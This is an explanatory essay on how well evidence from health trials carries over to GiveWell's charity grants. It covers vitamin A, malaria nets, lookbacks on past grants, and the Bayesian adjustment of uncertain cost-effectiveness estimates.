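Vitamin A deficiency makes children more vulnerable to infection. In the early 1980s, the eye doctor Alfred Sommer and colleagues randomly assigned 450 villages in Aceh, Indonesia, to receive high-dose vitamin A capsules right away or later. Preschool children in the villages that received capsules first died about a third less often. A trial in Nepal found 30% fewer deaths and one in Ghana found 19% fewer, while trials in Sudan and in Hyderabad, India, found no clear benefit. A Cochrane review that pooled 17 trials found a 24% reduction in deaths, with a confidence interval of 17% to 31%.

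The later DEVTA trial was several times larger than all of these trials combined. It followed about one million children in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh from 1999 to 2004. Researchers randomly assigned half of 72 administrative blocks (subdivisions of districts) to give children a vitamin A capsule every six months. Deaths were only 4% lower in those blocks, with a confidence interval from 11% lower to 3% higher. The results were not published until 2013. When the DEVTA team combined them with eight earlier trials, the reduction was 11% (5% to 16%). Cochrane's later reviews, with about 1.2 million children, found a 12% reduction (7% to 17%).

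Sommer and other defenders of the earlier trials doubted that DEVTA had delivered as many capsules as it reported, given how few staff it had for so many children. If they are right, DEVTA measured a weak programme and provides little evidence about vitamin A itself. That is little reassurance to donors, though, because charities also have to deliver capsules to very large numbers of children on a small budget.

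Researchers also disagree about which statistical model to use. Cochrane's 12% reduction comes from a fixed-effect model, which assumes that vitamin A has the same true effect everywhere and so gives the largest trial most of the weight. A random-effects model assumes that the effect differs between places, weights the trials more evenly, and gives a larger reduction. That assumption seems more natural here, since capsules should help most where children lack vitamin A. But if the effect varies, the average is less useful to a donor, who needs to know the effect in one particular place today.

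The benefit of vitamin A supplements depends on how many children in an area are deficient, and nobody has good data on this. GiveWell recently lowered its estimate of the deficiency rate among Nigerian children from 21.6% to 13.5%. If the benefit is proportional to the number of deficient children, this change reduces the estimated benefit by more than a third. A national survey would cost $1.5 million to $4 million, which GiveWell considers too much for the size of the grants it would inform. Some areas also now give children azithromycin, an antibiotic that prevents some of the same deaths, and ignoring this overlap would overstate the value of vitamin A by about 15%.

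GiveWell calls the case for vitamin A "categorically more uncertain" than the case for its other top charities, and is considering funding new trials. One possible design would give capsules to every area in random order, so that no child permanently goes without.

It still funds the programme because supplying a child with capsules costs only about $2 a year. As a rough illustration, GiveWell estimates that 9.4 of every 1,000 young children in Burkina Faso die each year. At that rate, saving a life would cost about $1,800 if vitamin A cuts deaths by 12%. With DEVTA's 4%, it would cost about $5,300, which is still close to the figure for nets. But DEVTA's interval also includes no effect, in which case the capsules would save no one. Trials have ruled out this possibility for nets, at least in the places and years they covered.

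### How well old results carry over

Deaton and Cartwright argue that applying a trial result elsewhere needs separate justification, partly because a treatment may work only together with other things that happened to be present in the trial, which they call support factors. The net trials had several of these. According to GiveWell, researchers in some trials visited homes to encourage people to use and look after their nets, more intensively than any current campaign it has seen. In most of the trials that compared nets with no nets, researchers also dipped the nets in fresh insecticide every six months. Deaton and Cartwright also warn that a trial's average result can show that a village benefited overall without showing which children did.

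Eva Vivalt's *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020) uses 635 studies of 20 kinds of development programme, from cash transfers to microfinance, to measure how much results differ. For the typical programme and outcome, using the existing studies to predict another study's result would get the direction right only about 60% of the time. Programmes run by governments also had smaller effects than those run by researchers or charities. Nets might therefore work less well in distribution campaigns than in trials, since researchers ran the trials while national malaria programmes usually run the campaigns. Still, the way nets stop mosquitoes probably varies less between countries than the way families use loans.

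The biggest change since the trials is that mosquitoes have become more resistant to the insecticide on nets. In a 2018 update to *Insecticide Resistance and Malaria Control* (2016), GiveWell guessed very roughly that resistance had made nets about a third less effective where the Against Malaria Foundation worked. GiveWell's 2023 model is more detailed. In Uganda, the standard insecticide killed only 38% as many mosquitoes in laboratory tests as GiveWell assumes it did at the time of the trials. GiveWell attributes 73% of a net's protection to the insecticide and 27% to the netting, so a standard net in Uganda should keep 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.38, or about 55%, of its original effect. Newer nets add a chemical called PBO that weakens the mosquitoes' resistance. GiveWell estimates that these nets lose only 4% of their effect in the 82% of Uganda where PBO helps, which reduces the loss in the calculation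 to 11%.

PBO also wears off, so GiveWell now reduces its estimate of the effectiveness of PBO nets by 20% in their second year and 40% in their third. It has increasingly bought nets with a second insecticide, chlorfenapyr, which it thinks overcomes much of the resistance.

Children are also much less likely to die now. In the trial areas, a 17% reduction in deaths saved 5.6 lives per 1,000 children a year, which implies that about 33 per 1,000 were dying each year without nets. At the 9.4 per 1,000 that GiveWell estimates for Burkina Faso, the same 17% reduction would save only 1.6. Better health care and earlier net campaigns have left fewer deaths to prevent, so a donation saves fewer lives. GiveWell therefore recalculates the death rate for each place instead of reusing the trials' lives saved per 1,000.

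Defenders of nets reply that large programmes have matched the trial results. Lim, Fullman and colleagues (2011), in *Net Benefits*, compared households with and without nets in surveys from many countries, and found about 23% fewer deaths among young children in households that owned one. Eisele and Steketee (2011), in *African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs and Achieve What the Clinical Trials Predicted*, took this as confirmation that national programmes worked about as well as the trials. However, families with nets may differ from others in ways that also protect children, and these surveys were done before insecticide resistance had spread as far as it has now.

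Dolan, BenYishay and colleagues used a stronger design in the DRC. With survey data on 52,656 children from 2007 and 2013–14, they compared how child deaths changed as a national net campaign reached different provinces at different times. In rural areas with above-median malaria, the risk of dying before age five fell by 41%, or 3.7 percentage points (1.3 to 6.0). They detected no effect in areas with less malaria. The 41% looks too large for nets alone, but the low end of the interval, about 14%, is close to what the trials found. The difference between areas also supports Deaton and Cartwright, since the effect of the same nets varied widely within one country, depending on how much malaria there was to prevent.

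Cochrane considered resistance in its 2018 update but judged the evidence too unclear to lower its rating of the trials. GiveWell's analysis of the 2023–24 DRC survey is more relevant to donors today. GiveWell reports that recent campaigns reduced malaria infections and child deaths by margins "broadly consistent" with its earlier predictions. It has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis, which supported the largest grant GiveWell has ever made.

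### Knowing that a programme helps and knowing what it costs

These checks make it very likely that nets still save lives in places with a lot of malaria, but the cost per death averted is much less certain. For the $276 million DRC grant, GiveWell sees a 50% chance that the true cost-effectiveness is between 5.4 and 20.8 times its benchmark. The bottom of that range is below its funding threshold of 6 times. The best estimate for the grant is about $4,100 per death averted. If the cost falls in proportion as the multiple rises, the same range is roughly $3,200 to $12,000 per death averted.

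Changes in GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates, and in the grants based on them, come mostly from numbers that no trial measured. In 2024 GiveWell began checking its disease estimates against more than one source. It roughly estimates that this led it to make about $34 million of grants that it probably would not have made otherwise, and to turn down about $14 million that it probably would have approved. More than $29 million went to malaria programmes in Chad, where its usual source had badly underestimated the disease. GiveWell also decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign in the Nigerian state of Anambra because the disease estimate there had been too high, although the trial results for nets had not changed.

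The $2,000 cost gap between vitamin A and nets in GiveWell's list is small compared with this uncertainty, so it is a poor reason to prefer one to the other. A donor who wants the highest expected value might still choose vitamin A, but one who mainly wants to avoid a donation that achieves nothing has good reason to choose nets, even though they cost more.

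## What happened when funded health programmes were checked afterwards

A cost-effectiveness estimate is a forecast, and a funder can check parts of it after spending the money. GiveWell had long followed its charities' performance, but it did not publish its first formal reviews of past grants, which it calls lookbacks, until 2025. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the transcript of a webinar held that June, covers four lookbacks. One grant had done about twice as much good as GiveWell predicted, and another had reached about a third of the expected number of people.

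According to GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, a review usually takes place two to three years after the grant. Researchers update inputs in the original model, such as the cost per child, the number of people reached and the share who would have got the same help anyway. The new values come from the charity's records, recent surveys and conversations with people who know the programme. They then rerun the model and compare the new result with the original one.

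The number of deaths averted is therefore a calculation even in hindsight. Alex Cohen, a programme director at GiveWell, said that GiveWell has no new trial of the vaccination charity New Incentives' programme and extrapolates from the old one. If GiveWell concludes that a grant saved twice as many lives as predicted, it usually has new information on costs or coverage and has kept its earlier assumption about how much the treatment protects each child.

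### Cheaper vaccinations and less need for vitamin A

GiveWell expected its first $17 million grant to New Incentives to avert 4,300 deaths, and now thinks it averted about 7,900, at a cost of roughly $2,200 per death averted instead of $4,000. This is mainly because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of the expected $40. The charity grew quickly, which spread its fixed costs over more children. It also looked for savings, and the Nigerian currency lost value, so each dollar bought more. GiveWell had not worked out how much each factor contributed, which matters for future grants because exchange rates can move back.

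Other results were mixed. The first version of the review, GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), reports that clinics ran short of at least one vaccine on about 28% of payment days, up from 7% during the trial. Most of these shortages were of vaccines that account for little of the benefit. Only 8 of GiveWell's 21 forecasts about the programme were accurate. Cohen recalled that the original estimate had been close to GiveWell's funding threshold and that staff had wondered whether to make the grant. A funder that treated the estimate as exact could easily have turned down one of its best opportunities.

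That first version also contained a serious mistake in the cost per death averted. It credited all $120 million that GiveWell had given New Incentives with averting about 27,000 deaths. GiveWell found the mistake twelve days after announcing the results, and the corrected total was about 45,000. The mistake was nearly as large as the forecasting error that the check had uncovered. GiveWell also decided that the comparison had been misleading because some of the money was still unspent, so it limited the comparison to the first grant.

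The other early review, of a $7.5 million grant to Helen Keller Intl for vitamin A supplements in five Nigerian states, had the opposite result. The charity delivered about 11 million supplements in the first two years, as planned. GiveWell had predicted that this would avert 2,200 deaths, but its corrected figures show about 450.

Two assumptions did most of the damage. When GiveWell made the grant in 2021, it believed that 25% of Nigerian children were deficient in vitamin A, and a newer national survey led it to lower this to 14%. It had also guessed that only 5% of children would get the supplements without the charity, and now puts that share at about 45%, so the programme adds coverage for 55% of children instead of 95%. Together these changes leave about a third of the original benefit:

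(14 ÷ 25) × (55 ÷ 95) ≈ 0.32

Lower estimates of measles and diarrhoea further reduced the grant's estimated cost-effectiveness, which fell from 24 times GiveWell's benchmark to between 2 and 11 times, depending on the state. Checking only whether the capsules arrived would have made the grant look like a success.

Acting on the new estimates also caused problems. Helen Keller left two of the states soon after starting work there because GiveWell's figures for them were low. The state governments were unhappy, and both reported that coverage dropped afterwards. GiveWell considers its state-level figures especially unreliable and says it will be slower to act on small changes in them. It still funds vitamin A supplements. More recently, it estimated that they reduce the risk of death by 1% to 11% in the places it models, compared with 19% in the trials it uses. However, it rates its latest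 grant at 25 times its benchmark because it can now choose locations more precisely.

### Water dispensers that few people used

In January 2022 GiveWell recommended about $65 million for Evidence Action, a charity that runs chlorine dispensers at rural water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. People turn a valve to add chlorine to their container before filling it. By the end of 2023 the charity was running about 53,000 dispensers, slightly more than planned, and had spent 8% less than budgeted. Its own monitoring showed 56% of households chlorinating their water, compared with a forecast of 55%.

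The first sign of trouble came when a separate study in Kenya, also funded by GiveWell, happened to cover some of the same villages and found much less chlorine in people's water. Evidence Action then ran two surveys side by side in 69 Kenyan villages. Its own staff used their normal method, while independent interviewers tried to visit every household. The independent survey implied about 40% fewer users.

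When GiveWell published its *Lookback* on the grant in September 2025, there was no direct evidence from Uganda or Malawi. GiveWell assumed a smaller problem there, lowered its overall estimate of users by about 20%, and cut the grant's cost-effectiveness from 7 to 5 times its benchmark. Independent surveys in those two countries then found about 2 million users where earlier estimates had implied 5 million, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, so the lookback had missed most of the shortfall.

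Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* reports that about 70% fewer people had detectable chlorine in their water than the charity's earlier monitoring had indicated. The charity had sampled households from lists made by the volunteers who promote the dispensers, which tended to leave out people who did not use them. Its own field staff tested the water by matching a sample to a colour wheel, which takes some judgement. Supervisors phoned 5% to 10% of the households, but the calls only confirmed that the visits had followed procedure.

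Julie Faller, another GiveWell programme director, said that three or four such biases multiplied together. For example, if four biases each inflated the count by a third, the true number would be (3/4)⁴, or 32%, of the reported one. Faller attributes most of the gap to staff departing from the written protocol. Evidence Action blames the design, because the people collecting the data worked alongside those running the programme. If the charity is right, stricter training would not be enough, and a funder needs to pay someone else to do the counting. GiveWell's outside surveys of Evidence Action's water programmes cost $900,000, only about 1.4% of the size of the grant.

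Low use had several causes. About 30% of the dispensers in the outside survey were empty, and some families ignored full ones nearby. Evidence Action is closing the programme in Malawi and giving up almost half of its dispensers in Uganda, and GiveWell did not renew its funding for either country. Neither organisation measured whether the chlorine people used saved children's lives. GiveWell assumes that the programme cut child deaths by about 6%, with a middle range of 3% to 10%, and is considering a large trial.

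### Testing nets with the dates of campaigns

GiveWell also used the staggered dates of malaria net campaigns in the DRC to look for an effect on deaths. A child born just after a campaign probably spends the first year of life sleeping under a new net, while one born just before it may not. Within a single province, a general improvement in child survival could look like an effect of the nets, so researchers compared provinces whose campaigns fell at different times and allowed for a different background trend in each. The data on births and deaths came from mothers' recollections in the 2023–24 national survey.

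At the June webinar, Cohen said that GiveWell had predicted a fall in child mortality of about 25% and that the lookback had found a very similar fall. Two months later, GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reported a weaker result for rural areas with a lot of malaria. Children born in the year after a campaign had 16% lower mortality, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so it includes no effect. A joint test of all the groups born after a campaign gives stronger evidence, with a pattern that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time.

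The smaller figure fits GiveWell's model better than the larger one. The model predicts that nets cut malaria deaths by 28% in their first year. If malaria causes up to half of child deaths in these areas, total child deaths should fall by at most 14%. A 25% fall in all deaths would exceed the model's prediction. GiveWell had not published the full analysis by August 2026, so outsiders could not see why the two results differ. The evidence supports the view that recent campaigns saved lives on roughly the predicted scale, but it is too imprecise to show how many.

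GiveWell also paid for interviews in five provinces, mostly in places where campaigns had run into trouble. Interviewees described fraud, nets used to make log rafts, and distributors who gave extra nets to acquaintances. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, thought problems on this scale were consistent with the model's existing assumptions.

The most useful finding for future grants was about how long nets last. GiveWell found that over 80% of infants slept under a net in the months after a campaign, but only about 50% did two years later, and it predicts about 20% after three years. It has set aside money to run campaigns every 24 months instead of every 30 in up to five provinces.

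### Advising governments in Tanzania and India

Some of GiveWell's grants pay for advice to governments, known as technical assistance. Even a well-measured improvement after such a grant may have had another cause. Between 2016 and 2022, GiveWell gave about $13 million to Results for Development (R4D), which helped Tanzania supply its clinics with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for childhood pneumonia. R4D first bought the drug itself and later helped the health ministry forecast demand, purchase supplies and monitor stocks.

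In surveys for GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on these grants, the share of government clinics with the drug in stock rose from 48% in March 2017 to 90% in March 2022. But the government had wanted to increase supply from the start and had asked for help, so stocks might have risen anyway. GiveWell also had no reliable figure from before the first shipment, because it thought holding back medicine to collect one would be unethical.

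As a substitute for a control group, R4D tracked medicines that the grant did not target. For several of them the figures begin only in May 2020, after most of the rise in amoxicillin had already happened, and what they imply depends on the medicine:

| Medicine | Clinics with stock, May 2020 | Clinics with stock, March 2022 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin tablets (the grant's target) | 80% | 90% | +10 |
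| Zinc and rehydration salts | 69% | 59% | −10 |
| Iron and folic acid | 76% | 90% | +14 |
| Paracetamol | 62% | 99% | +37 |

Amoxicillin did well compared with zinc and rehydration salts, but badly compared with paracetamol. R4D considers zinc and rehydration salts a relevant comparison because they lost the same outside funding in 2016, but this comparison also makes the grant look best. GiveWell says it made a mistake by not choosing the comparison in advance.

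It therefore relied on interviews. GiveWell's Adam Salisbury travelled to Tanzania and asked officials what R4D had done. The ministry had been predicting demand from the number of tablets that clinics handed out. Clinics that had run out handed out none, so shortages made demand look low and led the ministry to buy too little. R4D helped the ministry add population and pneumonia figures, which raised the forecast by 35%. The ministry's chief pharmacist, who met GiveWell without R4D present, confirmed that R4D had helped revise the forecasts.

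GiveWell originally estimated the programme at 5 times its benchmark, and its best guess in hindsight is 9 times, with a middle range of 2 to 13. Salisbury would support such a grant again, but now spends less time on detailed models and more on the theory of change and whether the grantee has a good relationship with the government. A funder of AI policy work must judge in much the same way whether advice changed a decision. The link from that decision to a benefit is better established in the Tanzanian case, because amoxicillin is a standard treatment for pneumonia. The remaining doubt there is mostly about who got the drug onto the shelves.

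The evidence from India is weaker. Since 2013 GiveWell has given about $10 million to Evidence Action to help Indian states run school deworming days. In five states with government figures from before and after, coverage rose from about 55% to 80% within three years. Crediting Evidence Action with the whole increase would make the work about 25 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on the Indian grants estimates 8 times, with a middle range of 2 to 16. The estimate is lower partly because Evidence Action chose states with low coverage, where the government may have been trying to improve coverage anyway.

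The data also conflict. Surveys that Evidence Action supported show large falls in worm infections, while government surveys show much smaller ones, and GiveWell could not find out why. Officials praised the charity, but its staff were present. GiveWell had not estimated the cost-effectiveness of the Indian work in advance, so it had no prediction to test.

### GiveWell's search for its own mistakes

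In addition to lookbacks, which start from individual grants, GiveWell tried "red teaming" in 2023, in which staff look for flaws in their own organisation's research. They found four mistakes and ten weaker points in the work on its top charities.

One of the mistakes was underestimating how many children would get nets from other sources, but correcting it changed no grants. Relying on a single source for data on deaths and disease had larger consequences. For example, GiveWell found that two leading sources' estimates of maternal deaths in Nigeria differed about threefold.

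GiveWell estimates that the exercise led to about $37 million of grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and stopped about $20 million that it would have made. The combined $57 million equals about a sixth of the roughly $340 million it granted that year. Both results fell within the $5 million to $40 million GiveWell had predicted for each, but that range was wide and GiveWell was judging its own work.

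### How large the errors were

| Grant | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination payments, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | 1.8 times higher |
| Vitamin A, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | 4.9 times lower |
| Water dispensers, Uganda and Malawi | 5 million users | 2 million | 2.5 times lower |
| Malaria nets, DRC | About 25% fewer child deaths | About 25% in June 2026, 16% in August | Roughly as predicted |
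| Pneumonia drugs, Tanzania | 5 times the benchmark | 9 times (2 to 13) | 1.8 times higher, but very uncertain |

The estimates here were often wrong by a factor of two or three. Some were too high and others too low, so a donor cannot correct for the errors by lowering every estimate. The sample is small, and GiveWell chose its first cases partly because they were large and relevant to upcoming decisions. The true errors may also be larger than the table shows, because the reviews mostly updated costs, coverage and disease rates, and did not revisit harder questions such as how many deaths chlorine prevents.

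An error of this size is enough to move a health grant from well above GiveWell's funding threshold to below it. Estimates for AI safety can be wrong by far more. In the earlier illustration, a grant that lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1.9% saved an expected eight million lives. If the true reduction were a hundred times smaller, the grant would save an expected 80,000, and no survey could show which figure was right. A lookback on an AI fellowship might find that it cost half as much as planned, which would double its estimated value per dollar, but the estimate of its effect on risk could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

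## How to discount uncertain estimates: the Bayesian adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky argued that large errors in an estimate matter to a donor who wants the highest expected value, even if the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Such a donor should therefore not simply pick the option with the higher estimate. He proposed a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the prior, more strongly the less reliable the estimate is.

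### Three reviews or two hundred

Karnofsky's example is a choice between two restaurants. A new one has 3 online reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's score more, because three enthusiastic reviews could easily be luck. Someone who looked only at the averages would choose the new one.

BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, had a simple way around this problem. It gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 out of 5 at the time. Doing the same for the restaurants reverses their order:

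New restaurant: (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 ≈ 3.97

Older restaurant: (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 ≈ 4.70

The imaginary reviews act as a prior, and their number is a judgement call. The choice barely matters for the restaurants, since the older one stays ahead even with a single imaginary review. It mattered a lot for the beers, where Karnofsky believed that the site had once added more imaginary reviews and that reducing the number moved lesser-known beers above the mainstream ones at the top of the list.

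Choosing a prior is harder for charities than for beers. A beer site can calculate its average score, but nobody knows how much good the average charity does, and it isn't clear which average to use. A donor could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities, or everything people do to help others, and each comparison would give a different prior.

Karnofsky also thought that ranking charities by rough estimates would reward ignorance. Someone who could rescue a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit might walk past because of a wild guess that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. Charities would have a reason to hide their results if donors looked only at a flattering theoretical estimate.

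### Amodei's formula

GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, later one of Anthropic's founders, to work out the mathematics. His version assumes that the prior and the estimate error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The usual measure of a bell curve's spread is the standard deviation, and about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean. Squaring the standard deviation gives the variance. The adjusted mean is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance:

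adjusted mean = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose the average charity scores 0, the prior has a spread of 1, and someone estimates that one charity scores 10. If the estimate has an error of 0.5, the adjusted mean is 8. With an error of 1 it is 5, and with an error of 10 it is 0.1, barely above average.

Karnofsky was most interested in very rough estimates of very large benefits. If someone puts the value of a donation at X, but the truth could easily be zero or twice as much, the error is about as large as X itself. With the same prior, the formula becomes:

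adjusted mean = X ÷ (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to 0.1 and a claim of 100 to 0.01. Beyond a certain point, larger claims lead to smaller adjusted estimates.

This is very different from multiplying every rough estimate by a fixed discount. A donor who allows a 99.99% chance that an estimate of X is worthless still values the donation at 0.0001X, which has no limit as X grows. Karnofsky thought such discounts looked cautious but were often far too small. He used his own result to dismiss Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to justify an absurd choice.

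Further evidence can make a large claim more credible. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* considers several independent estimates that are equally rough and all equal X. With one estimate, the adjusted mean cannot exceed 0.5, whatever X is. This maximum rises to 1 with four estimates and 2 with sixteen. Separate estimates of one charity are rarely independent because they tend to share data and assumptions, so Karnofsky preferred to check a charity's story from as many different angles as possible.

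### How a 10% gain became 1.4%

In 2011 Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do the adjustment well with explicit numbers. He trusted the evidence for malaria nets more than the evidence for deworming, partly because deaths are easier to verify than milder illness, but he had trouble imagining a formula that would capture the difference. GiveWell later tried to quantify its doubts about deworming.

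The main evidence comes from a trial that the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer ran in western Kenya. They divided 75 schools into three groups of 25 by a method close to random assignment. One group started receiving deworming drugs in 1998, another in 1999 and the third later. Researchers surveyed the former pupils about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. Cohen reports that GiveWell pooled these surveys and found that income and consumption were roughly 10% higher for pupils whose schools started earlier.

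That is a remarkable return on a few cheap pills, and GiveWell does not believe it. Its prior was a gain of about 1%, which it reached by considering the ways in which deworming might plausibly affect later income. Other trials had found little sign that deworming improves weight, anaemia or test scores in the short term, so a large effect on adult income would be surprising. GiveWell's best guess is that a perfect repeat of the trial would find 13% of the measured effect:

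0.109 × 0.13 ≈ 0.014, or a gain of about 1.4%

GiveWell reached the 13% partly by informal judgement, but Amodei's formula shows what it implies. The prior gets about 96% of the weight and the trial about 4%:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10.9% ≈ 1.4%

The formula gives those weights only if the trial's error is nearly five times as wide as the prior. The choice of prior therefore matters more than the trial result. With the same weights, a prior of 3% would give a best guess of about 3.3%, more than twice the previous one.

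Such a strong prior also limits how much new evidence can change the answer. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, pointed out that the measured benefit of deworming seemed to fade. GiveWell then analyzed the surveys separately and found an effect of about 0.23 on a logarithmic scale after 10 years and 0.07 after 20. After GiveWell adjusted each result, the estimates were much closer, at 1.6% and 1.3%. It gave this analysis half the weight, because the surveys were noisy and measured income in different ways, and lowered its estimate of deworming's value by 10%.

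In 2015 two teams of epidemiologists published reanalyses of the original trial, which found problems there as well. Aiken and colleagues found a coding error in the estimate of how deworming affected nearby schools, where pupils may catch fewer worms when their neighbours take the drugs. After corrections, the total effect on school attendance fell from 7.5 to 3.9 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Davey and colleagues found strong evidence of better attendance when they combined the two years of the trial but weaker evidence when they analysed each year separately, and warned of a high risk of bias.

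GiveWell's *New deworming reanalyses and Cochrane review* replies that the attendance effect becomes significant again if one leaves out schools more than 3 kilometres away, and that GiveWell had relied on the income results rather than on attendance. GiveWell was more worried that an El Niño during the study may have made worms unusually common. The reply is fair, but better attendance was one of the few plausible explanations for higher incomes later. If the attendance effect is weaker, the prior for an income gain should be lower too.

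Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming charities comprehensive summary* rates the evidence for deworming as very low quality, partly because most of the long-term trial evidence comes from a single trial and its follow-up surveys. Surveying the same people three times can reduce random error in measuring their incomes, but it can't show whether deworming would have the same effect elsewhere.

GiveWell kept funding deworming because a treatment costs less than 50 cents. At that price, even a 1.4% gain is valuable if it lasts for a 40-year working life, as GiveWell assumed before it adjusted for the effect fading. According to *GWWC's Handling of Conflicting Funding Bars*, GiveWell estimated in November 2021 that one deworming charity was about 13 times as cost-effective as giving people cash.

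In August 2022 GiveWell nevertheless removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities. *Changes to our top charity criteria and a new giving option* explains that GiveWell's view of the programmes had not changed, but that the list now required "a high likelihood of substantial impact". Dan Stein, the chief economist at IDinsight, worried about extrapolating from one study in one region but still thought deworming a good investment (quoted in Green 2022, *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*). GiveWell agreed, and in March 2024 it recommended another $4.4 million for deworming in four countries (GiveWell, *Evidence Action's Deworm the World*).

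A discount for weak evidence is separate from a preference for certainty. GiveWell's discount had already lowered the expected value of deworming, but it was still high. The new criterion was for donors who also wanted to be fairly sure their money would achieve something.

### The optimizer's curse

The adjustment matters most when a donor picks the best-looking option from a long list. James Smith and Robert Winkler described the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is probably too high, because an option is more likely to rank first if its value was overestimated.

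Suppose that three charities each save 10 lives per million dollars, and that a researcher's estimate for each is equally likely to come out at 5 or 15. Every estimate is right on average. But the highest of the three is 15 unless all of them come out at 5, which happens one time in eight, so the average winning estimate is:

15 × 7/8 + 5 × 1/8 = 13.75

A donor who funds the winner expects almost 14 lives per million dollars and gets 10.

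If a more speculative charity also saves 10 lives, but its estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 20, then half the time it will rank first with an estimate that is double the truth. Donors who compare speculative charities with well-measured ones will therefore tend to choose the speculative ones when they are most overrated.

Bayesian adjustment removes this bias if the prior and the assumed size of the errors are right. Toby Ord of Giving What We Can compared the adjustment to retaking an IQ test. Someone who scores 150 will probably score lower the second time, because the population average is 100 and part of the first score was probably luck. *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* (Lewis, 2014) proposes a geometric way to estimate how much to lower a charity's score, with larger reductions for more speculative estimates.

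The curse implies that funded programmes should disappoint on average. GiveWell's lookbacks don't clearly show this, since the vaccination payments in Nigeria did much better than predicted and the vitamin A grant did much worse. GiveWell may already be discounting enough, or there may be too few lookbacks to tell.

### How wide is the prior?

Hardly anyone in the debate denied that donors should adjust rough estimates. Ord wrote in the comments on GiveWell's blog that Giving What We Can already did so informally. He also pointed out that maximizing expected value is fine if one calculates it correctly, and Karnofsky agreed. They disagreed about details that can change which charity ranks highest.

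Ord mainly objected to the shape of the prior. A normal distribution gives almost no chance to results far above the average. A log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, allows much larger successes. Ord considered it a useful but inaccurate approximation for health programmes in poor countries. Some programmes do harm, which a log-normal distribution cannot represent, and others save more money than they cost. He later added that a log-normal prior still gives too small a chance to enormous successes such as smallpox eradication.

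Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the width of the prior. He started from a published estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, could save a life for about $100. He assumed that this was better than 95% of such charities, and then worked out what a typical one would cost per life saved under different assumptions about how much charities vary:

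| Ratio between the ends of the middle 95% of charities | Cost per life saved at a typical charity |
|---|---|
| 10 | $260 |
| 100 | $670 |
| 1,000 | $1,700 |
| 10,000 | $4,500 |

Barry thought the bottom row was close to GiveWell's view and the top row was close to Giving What We Can's. The two organisations could accept the same $100 estimate and still disagree by a factor of 17 about a typical charity.

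He later noted that he had left out the error in the $100 estimate itself. If that estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten, Amodei's formula, applied to powers of ten, puts the charity at about $670 per life with the widest prior and about $240 with the narrowest, so the disagreement is smaller but remains.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about risks to humanity's future, thought a normal prior was plainly wrong. Vaccines in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charities in rich ones. Under a normal prior, the chance of a result 7 standard deviations above the median is less than one in hundreds of billions. Someone who held that prior would always think the vaccine data were more likely to be a mistake or a hoax than to be correct, however good the data were.

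Shulman also made what he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument". For a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades, astronomers found and checked 90% of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. If humanity has a long and populous future, protecting it so cheaply was an extraordinary bargain. Anyone with a narrow prior has to rule out such bargains, and therefore has to conclude that humanity has no such future. Shulman thought it absurd to learn this from one's beliefs about charities.

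Karnofsky accepted that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable, but he defended a log-normal one. He answered the doomsday argument by saying that humanity could have a good chance of surviving without today's charities having much effect on that chance. For example, the danger might be small, or other people might pay for the protection anyway. The philosopher Nick Beckstead added that past successes count against a narrow prior only if people could have expected them at the time, just as the fact that a few shares soared doesn't prove that investors could have picked them.

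These replies are somewhat convincing against the asteroid example, but less so against vaccines, whose benefits researchers measured and donors could know in advance. Any reasonable prior has to assign some probability to programmes being hundreds of times better than the typical one.

### Does error grow with the claim?

The result that larger claims count for less also depends on how quickly the error grows. Karnofsky assumed that it grows in proportion to the claim. Ord doubted that it should grow so much and suggested half the claim, or its square root. With a normal prior of mean 0 and spread 1, these assumptions give very different adjusted means:

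| Claim | Error always 1 | Error = square root of claim | Error = half of claim | Error = claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

If the error stays at 1, a larger claim always gives a higher adjusted mean. If the error grows with the square root of the claim, the adjusted mean keeps rising towards 1. Larger claims start to lower the adjusted mean only when the error grows faster than that.

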